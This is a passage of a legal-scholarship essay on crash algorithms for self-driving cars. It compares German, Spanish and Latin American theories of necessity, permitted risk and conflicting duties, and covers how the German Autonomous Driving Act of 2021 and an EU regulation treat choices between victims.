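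The rule depends heavily on when one asks who is in danger. Hilgendorf says the captain of a doomed aircraft must crash it in an almost uninhabited area rather than over a town, because everyone below is legally in equal danger while the plane is still far away. A programmer writes the code even longer before a crash, so by the same reasoning all road users would be in equal danger at that point, and the car should always save the larger group. Hilgendorf avoids this conclusion by judging the danger just before the collision, but does not explain why the captain may judge it earlier.

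Hilgendorf also writes that manufacturers may program a car to protect its occupants under all circumstances, except in a symmetrical community of danger. Taken literally, this would let the car mount the pavement and kill a pedestrian to save an occupant, which his rule against endangering outsiders forbids. His examples suggest a narrower meaning. A car need not drive into a concrete pillar to spare a group lying in the road. But if it is heading for a broken-down lorry full of explosives, and the blast would kill its occupant as well as the three people in the lorry, it must try to swerve, even at great risk to the occupant.

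Hilgendorf considers a choice between hitting a cyclist with a helmet and hitting one without. He recognises that hitting the better-protected cyclist encourages people to ride unprotected, but he does not accept road-safety education as the deciding factor when a life is at stake. He considers a manoeuvre that would almost certainly kill the unprotected cyclist impermissible. In less serious cases he would compare the likelihood of hitting each cyclist and ignore the helmets, though he calls this only one of several defensible policies. Unlike Coca-Vila, he does not give the careless rider a weaker claim.

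### Staying on course

In a chapter of Hilgendorf's volume, Joerden defends a simpler rule, which he develops from an old puzzle about a railway signalman. A wagon is rolling towards a train with 100 people on board, and the signalman can divert it onto a track where it will kill five workers. German law requires him to leave the switch alone. Joerden points out that this follows only if lives must not be weighed against each other and if the law distinguishes killing by acting from killing by letting things happen. To show that the second condition matters, he changes the numbers to five on each side. He thinks most Anglo-American criminal lawyers would then let the signalman choose, whereas under German law the signalman must still do nothing.

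Joerden applies the same reasoning to a car that can hit either five people, whose own vehicle has rolled out of a garage exit, or a child playing on the pavement. He argues that a program is certainly permissible if it does what the law requires of a human driver, which here is to drive straight on and hit the five. Whether the five are to blame makes no difference, because they would not be allowed to save themselves at the child's expense even if they were blameless. Coca-Vila would also spare the child, because the child has nothing to do with the danger.

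Joerden and Coca-Vila disagree about Otto's case of the pedestrian and the motorcyclist. Joerden's premise points towards driving on, because braking is the active intervention. Coca-Vila rejects this priority of omissions over actions, citing an earlier article by Joerden as a source for it.

Hilgendorf also rejects the idea that a car merely omits to swerve when it drives into somebody, since most injuries in road traffic would then be omissions. A marksman who hits someone could usually have aimed to one side, but nobody calls the shot an omission. Coca-Vila shares this premise, but he concludes that the car acts lawfully whichever way it goes if the victims' claims are equally strong, while Hilgendorf concludes that it acts unlawfully either way. In practice, Hilgendorf's ban on redistributing the chances of survival brings back much of what he has rejected, because it again gives priority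 to the car's existing course. Coca-Vila rejects that priority in his test for the dominus, which is why the two would treat the children in the emergency lane differently.

Wörner calls the programmer "Weichensteller 4.0", or signalman 4.0, and argues that he, like a signalman, may not divert danger onto other people to save a greater number. In her example, five young people run into the road, and the car can avoid them only by turning right and killing a mother and child. Wörner concludes that the car must stay on course. A programmer who breaks this rule has less of an excuse than a signalman, because he doesn't act under the psychological pressure that might excuse someone at the switch. Wörner adds that only parliament could permit him to break it, and that the Federal Constitutional Court's judgment on hijacked aircraft rules out such a statute.

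Wörner wrote partly in reply to Thomas Weigend, who argued in 2017 that the programmer faces a collision between two duties not to kill. By her account, Weigend would let the programmer fulfil either duty and use a random generator to choose. This resembles Coca-Vila's lottery but applies much more widely, because Coca-Vila draws lots only after asking who caused the danger and who has to bear it. In Wörner's example he would not draw lots, since the mother and child are outsiders.

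Wörner replies that the duties do not collide, because the programmer can fulfil all of them by programming nothing. To save the five, he would have to command the car to swerve, which in this situation amounts to a command to kill the mother and child. But a programmer who gives no instruction for a crash knows that the car will continue ahead, and Hilgendorf rightly observes that deciding not to decide also creates responsibility. Braking is an even harder case for her, because it too requires a command. If Otto's motorcyclist is following too closely, her reasoning seems to forbid the car to brake for the pedestrian, although everyone expects a car to do so.

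### Permitted risk

Since Hilgendorf regards every killing of an innocent person as wrong, he has to explain why the manufacturer is not punished for it. He relies on permitted risk, which in his view limits the care that the law demands from people who develop useful technology. He quotes Karl Binding, a criminal lawyer who wrote a century ago that the more indispensable an activity is, the greater the risk a person may take in doing it. Like the Ethics Commission after him, Hilgendorf compares the software to an airbag and clears a manufacturer who took proper care. In his view, proper care includes monitoring and improving the systems after selling them.

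Hilgendorf ties the defence of permitted risk to his programming rules. Binding allowed a risk only as far as it was necessary, and Hilgendorf concludes that the software must keep harm as low as possible. A manufacturer whose cars hit two children when they could have hit one would therefore lose the defence. He proposes a public approval procedure for such algorithms, which he calls an "Algorithmen-TÜV" after the German vehicle inspection. Coca-Vila does not need permitted risk for a car that follows his own rules, because he considers the manoeuvre itself lawful. But if he is wrong about a case, the programmer has no other defence to fall back on.

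Lawyers normally use permitted risk to answer a charge of negligence, but a programmer who specifies whom the car will hit seems to act knowingly. Hilgendorf denies that the programmer intends the death, because although such accidents are statistically almost certain, nobody knows when, where or to whom they will happen. That is not a strong argument by itself, since not knowing who will die wouldn't excuse someone who leaves a bomb at a railway station. But self-driving cars save many lives, so the argument depends on their benefit rather than on the programmer's ignorance.

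Wörner accepts permitted risk as a defence only where the programmer has written a correct algorithm and the car assesses the situation wrongly, for example by failing to detect a way out. She denies the defence to a programmer who deliberately directs the car at a mother and child. A programmer who sets the car to stay on course acts lawfully, in her view, and does not need it. Hilgendorf's comparison with airbags fits her position better than his own, because a car that assesses a situation wrongly has malfunctioned. Mitsch thinks permitted risk is the right solution, but notes that Engländer, Joerden and others have objected to it.

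By Hilgendorf's account, Engländer allows the defence only if an activity is generally useful and the person could not have prevented the harm in the particular case. He denies it to the user of the car, because different programming would easily have prevented the death, but later grants it to the manufacturer under certain conditions. Hilgendorf objects that only the manufacturer can change the programming. He would acquit the user on the simpler ground that a person who starts a properly working car cannot foresee the particular accident.

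These arguments about liability may not settle how the car should behave. If the user could not foresee the crash and the manufacturer took proper care, neither is punishable, and a court may not need to decide which victim the car should have hit. Coca-Vila expressly sets liability aside and looks for a standard of behaviour for the car. For Engländer, the two questions lead to similar results. Mitsch quotes him as saying that a manufacturer must not program a car to save its user by sacrificing another road user's life, unless that other person caused the danger. Coca-Vila applies the same rule to the pedestrian on the pavement, including the exception for defensive necessity. He does not answer whether users who alter the software so that it always protects them might have an excuse, but refers to Engländer on that question.

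### Can a car recognise fault?

The exception for people who caused the danger requires a car that can identify them. Mitsch criticises Engländer for taking this ability for granted. He quotes Weigend, who doubts that sensors could tell whether a man is in the road because he is drunk, because his heart has failed or because he is a police officer on duty. Mitsch also quotes Volker Erb, who thinks that computers will never be able to make such legal judgements, and cites Tatjana Hörnle and Wolfgang Wohlers (2018) for the same view. Such an inability would count against any priority rule based on fault, including Coca-Vila's.

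Coca-Vila deliberately sets technical problems aside to look for the ideal rule. The objection matters more in some cases than in others. A camera can detect whether a motorcyclist is wearing a helmet. The cyclist would probably keep his protection even if the car could not tell that the ten pedestrians were reckless, because he would still be an outsider. The objection is stronger in Otto's case, where Coca-Vila draws lots only because both victims were careless. If the pedestrian had stumbled into the road after a heart attack, the motorcyclist alone would be at fault, and the car should probably brake. A car that cannot distinguish the two situations would sometimes draw lots when one person had the better claim.

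Mitsch adds facts that would be even harder for a car to recognise. A mother sees a car heading for her four-year-old child and desperately signals for it to hit her instead. In his view, her consent could help to justify even killing her, and the car would then not be allowed to injure the child. In another example, a man at the roadside is pointing a gun at someone. If he is a robber, the car may hit him to defend his victim, but not if he is a police officer making a lawful arrest. Coca-Vila does not discuss consent by the person hit, though he accepts that a passenger's wishes may count as long as they do not harm others.

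### The neglected conditions of section 34

Mitsch's wider complaint is that writers on self-driving cars examine whether one interest substantially outweighs another but neglect the other conditions of section 34. The danger must be present, and no one is in danger while the programmer is working. Mitsch even says that the programmer creates a danger for the people towards whom the car will later swerve. There must also be no other way to avert the danger, yet the authorities could avert it by refusing to allow self-driving cars. Mitsch does not want that, but he expects those who rely on section 34 to explain why that option is unavailable. Finally, someone who claims the defence must normally know of the actual emergency, and a programmer can only imagine one.

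The complaint applies less to Coca-Vila than to writers who ask whether the programmer is liable, because he applies the rules of necessity to the car's conduct in the crash, when the danger is already present. But when he criticises the priority of omissions, he says that under that rule the programmer or the user would have committed unlawful homicide if the car braked. If the programmer or user can be guilty when the car takes the wrong course, they also need a justification when it takes the right one, and they acted before the danger arose. Coca-Vila does not explain how a justification that arises during the crash can cover that earlier act.

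Legislation could fill this gap. Joerden notes that if parliament approved cars with a particular program for emergencies, criminal law might have to treat the approval as a permission, provided it was constitutional. Coca-Vila wants parliament to set the algorithms anyway. The programmer could then rely on the statute, and parliament would use the rules of necessity as a guide in writing it.

Mitsch's condition of adequate means is also relevant to the helmet case. Many German lawyers think that nobody may take blood from a person by force, even to save a life, and Mitsch asks why a car should then be allowed to injure a pedestrian to save its occupants. The same question arises for the motorcyclist whom Coca-Vila's car hits to save another rider. Coca-Vila would answer that solidarity obliges people to accept small intrusions, but a forced blood sample is also a small intrusion, probably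 smaller than being hit by a car on a motorway.

Mitsch proposes testing any claim that a harmful act is lawful by asking whether one could accept that its victim has no right of self-defence. In his example, a lorry driver rams a self-driving car, killing its occupants, to save an unconscious man lying in the road. In the emergency lane case, Coca-Vila would have to say that a lorry driver who rammed the car to save the two children had unlawfully killed a passenger whose car was acting lawfully. Hilgendorf insists that people a car is about to hit may dodge or defend themselves, and Joerden would allow a father to protect his child from the car.

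But an unlawful manoeuvre by the car may not give its victims a right of self-defence against the occupants. Self-defence requires an attack by a human being, and Mitsch points out that nobody in a self-driving car is driving it. He concludes that only the rules of aggressive necessity apply against the occupants. On his analysis, the lorry driver could not lawfully kill the passenger even if the car had no right to enter the lane.

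## Reception in later scholarship and law, 2018 to 2026

Later writers have used Coca-Vila's general theory of conflicting duties more than his article on self-driving cars. The Argentine lawyer María Florencia Suarez describes the article at length and adopts part of it. A Spanish review and a German article discuss the theory behind it, while other authors address the same problem without discussing him. His influence on the debate about cars therefore seems small, although several of these works are relevant to his conclusions.

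### The Spanish objection

*Los límites de la normativización del Derecho penal en situaciones de necesidad* (Cuello Contreras, 2022) reviewed the 2016 book in which Coca-Vila developed his test for the dominus. The review does not mention self-driving cars, so readers can only infer its consequences for them.

In the book, Coca-Vila ranks conflicting duties in two steps. He first compares the people in need, so a doctor at the scene of a crash must treat an old man with a heart attack before the driver whose carelessness caused the crash. If this comparison ends in a tie, Coca-Vila asks how strong the rescuer's duty to each person is, so a father must save his own child before a stranger. If the duties are also equally strong, the rescuer may choose whom to help.

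Cuello Contreras calls this a major contribution and accepts most of the results, but he denies that Coca-Vila can derive them from legal status alone. In his view, the theory still depends at decisive points on comparing the value of what is at stake, and on the traditional rule that a duty not to harm comes before a duty to rescue. He argues that killing someone and failing to save someone are separate offences, and that the law has to justify the act or omission itself. However strong a person's duty to somebody in danger, the law cannot oblige him to kill a third person to save them. Cuello Contreras also thinks that a justification leaves more room for choice than Coca-Vila allows, so that a father who saves a stranger instead of his own child may also act lawfully.

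The objection matters most in the emergency lane case. Coca-Vila treats the turn into the lane as part of the danger before he asks whom the danger threatens, so he never has to justify the turn as a killing. Cuello Contreras would presumably start with the turn, which kills two children who would otherwise live. Saving one passenger cannot justify that. Even if the law permitted the turn, it could not require it, but Coca-Vila writes that the car must enter the lane.

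Cuello Contreras does not apply the priority of not harming in every case. He agrees that a mountain guide may cut the rope of a climber who is certain to die if this saves another. In Otto's case, he agrees that braking and not braking are both lawful, since he thinks fate has already touched both victims. The second concession is awkward for him because the motorcyclist, like the children in the lane, is physically safe unless the car changes what it is doing. He could distinguish them by the motorcyclist's carelessness, or by the fact that everyone expects cars to brake, but these are the kind of legal criteria whose limits he wants to show.

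The review also bears on the case of the ten reckless pedestrians. Cuello Contreras accepts that people who cause a danger must let others be saved first, but he says this creates no duty to actively sacrifice those who caused it, and that Coca-Vila does not claim otherwise. In the article on cars, however, Coca-Vila requires the car to steer towards the ten. Cuello Contreras exempts defensive necessity from his rule against active sacrifice, so he could permit this manoeuvre, but he would hardly require it. A programmer would then have two lawful options, and someone would still have to choose between them.

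The two also disagree about which article of the Spanish Penal Code applies. Coca-Vila bases the collision of duties on Article 20.7, which exempts a person who fulfils a duty, while Cuello Contreras prefers Article 20.5, the general provision on necessity. The choice could affect the emergency lane case in Spain, because only Article 20.5 requires that the harm caused be no greater than the harm avoided. Two deaths seem a greater harm than one, unless a court refuses, like Coca-Vila, to add lives together.

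### Argentina and Chile

In *Inteligencia Artificial y Derecho Penal*, Suarez agrees with Coca-Vila that crash algorithms need a justification rather than an excuse, and that the car must stay off the pavement. She accepts the pavement rule even though she expects it to put off buyers, and even though pedestrians too would benefit if more people bought safer cars.

Coca-Vila relies on the purpose of the emergency lane, which existed before the emergency. Suarez instead argues that the car's course is foreseeable because its program sends it to the lane. If programming were enough, a manufacturer could make any manoeuvre foreseeable by writing it into the software, and whoever stood in the way would become the dominus. Coca-Vila's test needs a plan independent of the crash algorithm, because the test is supposed to assess that algorithm. Suarez does not say whether she accepts that the car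 may kill the children.

She presents the lottery favourably, for Coca-Vila's reasons, but in her conclusion she lets the person facing two duties choose by his own criteria, the freedom Coca-Vila wanted to take away from programmers. She also differs from him on numbers. She argues that if everyone is in the same danger and some will die anyway, the car should always save as many as possible, yet she lists this among the open questions at the end. Her account of the German Ethics Commission presents the same principle as a settled rule, although the Commission's members disagreed about it.

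Suarez also reports a proposal by the criminal lawyer Luís Greco, who combines permitted risk with the collision of duties. Permitted risk explains why the law tolerates the programmer's work, and the collision of duties provides the criteria for choosing between victims. Combining them might help Coca-Vila justify what the programmer did before the danger arose.

The Chilean lawyers Guerra Espinosa and Tisné Niemann (2021), in *Vehículos autónomos y estado de necesidad*, do not cite Coca-Vila. They ask what a pedestrian may do to a car about to hit him. In their example, a fully autonomous car swerves to avoid several road workers and heads for a police officer. He shoots at a tyre, the car hits a wall and the passengers die. The lawyers consider the shot lawful under the doctrine of double effect, which can permit a harm that someone foresees but does not use as a means. In a variation,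 the tyres contain no air and the car will stop only if nobody inside is alive, so the officer shoots the passengers. The lawyers reject this in principle, but waver if there is only one passenger, whose death they are prepared to treat as a side effect of disabling the car.

The Chilean Penal Code requires only that the harm caused not be substantially greater than the harm avoided, a lower threshold than in Spain or Germany. Guerra Espinosa and Tisné Niemann therefore use double effect to supply a limit that the Code's wording lacks. They also doubt that the officer could rely on defensive necessity, because the passengers cannot control the car and its software chose the course. This objection counts against Coca-Vila's remark that a passenger accepts the consequences of a hazardous activity, but it does not affect his main argument about the pavement, which does not depend on the occupant's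 responsibility.

### Schuster in 2023

Coca-Vila published an English article on conflicting duties in 2019. Schuster cites it in six footnotes of a 2023 article on hospital triage and self-driving cars, mostly for general points, such as the doubt that a doctor's guilt should depend on whether he acted or omitted to act. Schuster does not cite Coca-Vila's article on self-driving cars.

In Schuster's first triage case, five patients need the only two ventilators. The doctor may choose whom to treat, because he cannot fulfil five duties with two machines. In the second, a doctor wants to disconnect an 83-year-old to ventilate a 35-year-old with better prospects. Schuster says the doctor may not do this, because the older patient already has a secure legal position. The programmer resembles the first doctor, because road users have no such position yet. The programmer faces a collision between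 duties not to kill, like someone pushed forward by a panicking crowd who must tread on one of two people lying in front of him.

Schuster wants the programmer to give as many people as possible the chance of survival, and sees no advantage in a random choice. But if a group of drunk people ran across the street, he would count their recklessness against them, because it seems unfair for an uninvolved person to suffer for it. This reasoning would probably spare the cyclist in Coca-Vila's example. Schuster makes an exception for children, who are at special risk in traffic and whom German civil law does not hold responsible before the age of ten. A similar exception would probably fit Coca-Vila's rule, which also depends on who is responsible for the danger. Schuster is undecided about whether the car should favor riders without helmets, who need more protection, because this could give riders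 an incentive not to wear one.

### What the German Act of 2021 requires

The German parliament adopted neither Coca-Vila's programme nor any other complete one. Its Autonomous Driving Act of July 2021 requires cars with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system. Kirchmair sets out the three conditions in section 1e of the Road Traffic Act:

1. The system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm.
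2. If it cannot avoid harming one of several different legal interests, it must take their importance into account, and human life has the highest priority.
3. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not weigh them further by personal characteristics.

A decree of June 2022 adds that a car must not put the protection of its occupants above that of other road users or bystanders. Kirchmair traces this rule to a Mercedes representative's statement that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. Parliament adopted the ban on using personal characteristics from the Ethics Commission's rule 9, but not the rest of that rule. The Act contains no general ban on offsetting victims against one another, and no explicit duty to save the larger group.

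A manufacturer could probably program two of Coca-Vila's five results without difficulty. A car that stays off the pavement does not put its occupant before the pedestrian, and a car that draws lots between one pedestrian and one motorcyclist uses no personal characteristics. The case of the ten pedestrians and the cyclist is less clear. Running into the road is conduct, not a personal characteristic, so the software is probably allowed to use it. But a car that kills ten people to spare one hardly seems designed to reduce harm, unless the first condition does not refer to total harm. A lottery with equal odds between two pedestrians and one motorcyclist raises the same doubt.

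In the helmet case, the Act supports hitting the rider with the helmet if he will suffer only bruises. If he would break a bone, however, Coca-Vila would let the other rider die, which conflicts with the highest priority the Act gives to human life. In the emergency lane case, the car would save its occupant by killing two bystanders, which the decree appears to forbid. Coca-Vila could reply that the car is using the lane for its purpose and not favouring anybody. But the decree covers cases where protecting the occupants means endangering others, and its wording makes no exception for manoeuvres that people expect.

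### Kirchmair's case for the larger group

Manufacturers decide the cases that the Act does not regulate. Kirchmair criticises this, and Coca-Vila would have reason to agree, but they would fill the gap differently. Kirchmair relies on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life and obliges states to take precautions against deadly risks. In his view, Article 2 neither forbids nor requires a rule favouring the larger group, but the duty to protect life may well support one.

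Kirchmair considers a random choice inadequate because it leads to more deaths in total. He does not discuss Coca-Vila, but his objection directly challenges the lottery. Coca-Vila's refusal to add up lives concerns what the people in the crash owe each other. It is less relevant to Kirchmair's question of what a state owes to everyone on its roads before any crash.

Kirchmair also warns against simply carrying over the old criminal law cases to self-driving cars, because in those cases lawyers asked after the event whether to punish somebody. The warning only partly applies to Coca-Vila, because the rules on justification set out in advance what people may do.

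Kirchmair also argues that real cars will rarely choose between certain deaths and will mostly compare probabilities. This point is harder to accommodate, because Coca-Vila's dilemmas assume that the outcome is known or nearly so. Suppose the occupant has a 90% chance of dying if the car stays on the road, and the pedestrian has a 1% chance of dying if the car mounts the pavement. Section 34 takes the degree of danger into account, as does Coca-Vila when he measures an interest. The occupant's interest might then substantially outweigh the pedestrian's, which would permit the car to mount the pavement. Coca-Vila's method can deal with such figures, but he does not say how large the difference must be.

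Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo have since written a book on regulating these dilemmas. In *Enter Technico*, a review of the book, Hölzer (2025) writes that Kirchmair and Paulo hold that the people must decide whom to save. Coca-Vila also leaves the decision to the legislator, but expects it to follow the existing principles of justification. The difference matters because, as Kirchmair reports, survey respondents strongly prefer saving the larger group.

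Spain has similar rules through a European Commission regulation of August 2022 on the approval of fully automated vehicles, which applies directly in every member state. Kirchmair quotes its ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics and its rule that people outside the car must not rank below those inside. Manufacturers should also take the vulnerability of road users into account, which again favours the rider without a helmet. The regulation requires the car to minimise risks to its occupants and other road users, but has no express rule on whether a car may turn towards one person to save several. Kirchmair thinks lawyers could interpret the requirement either way.
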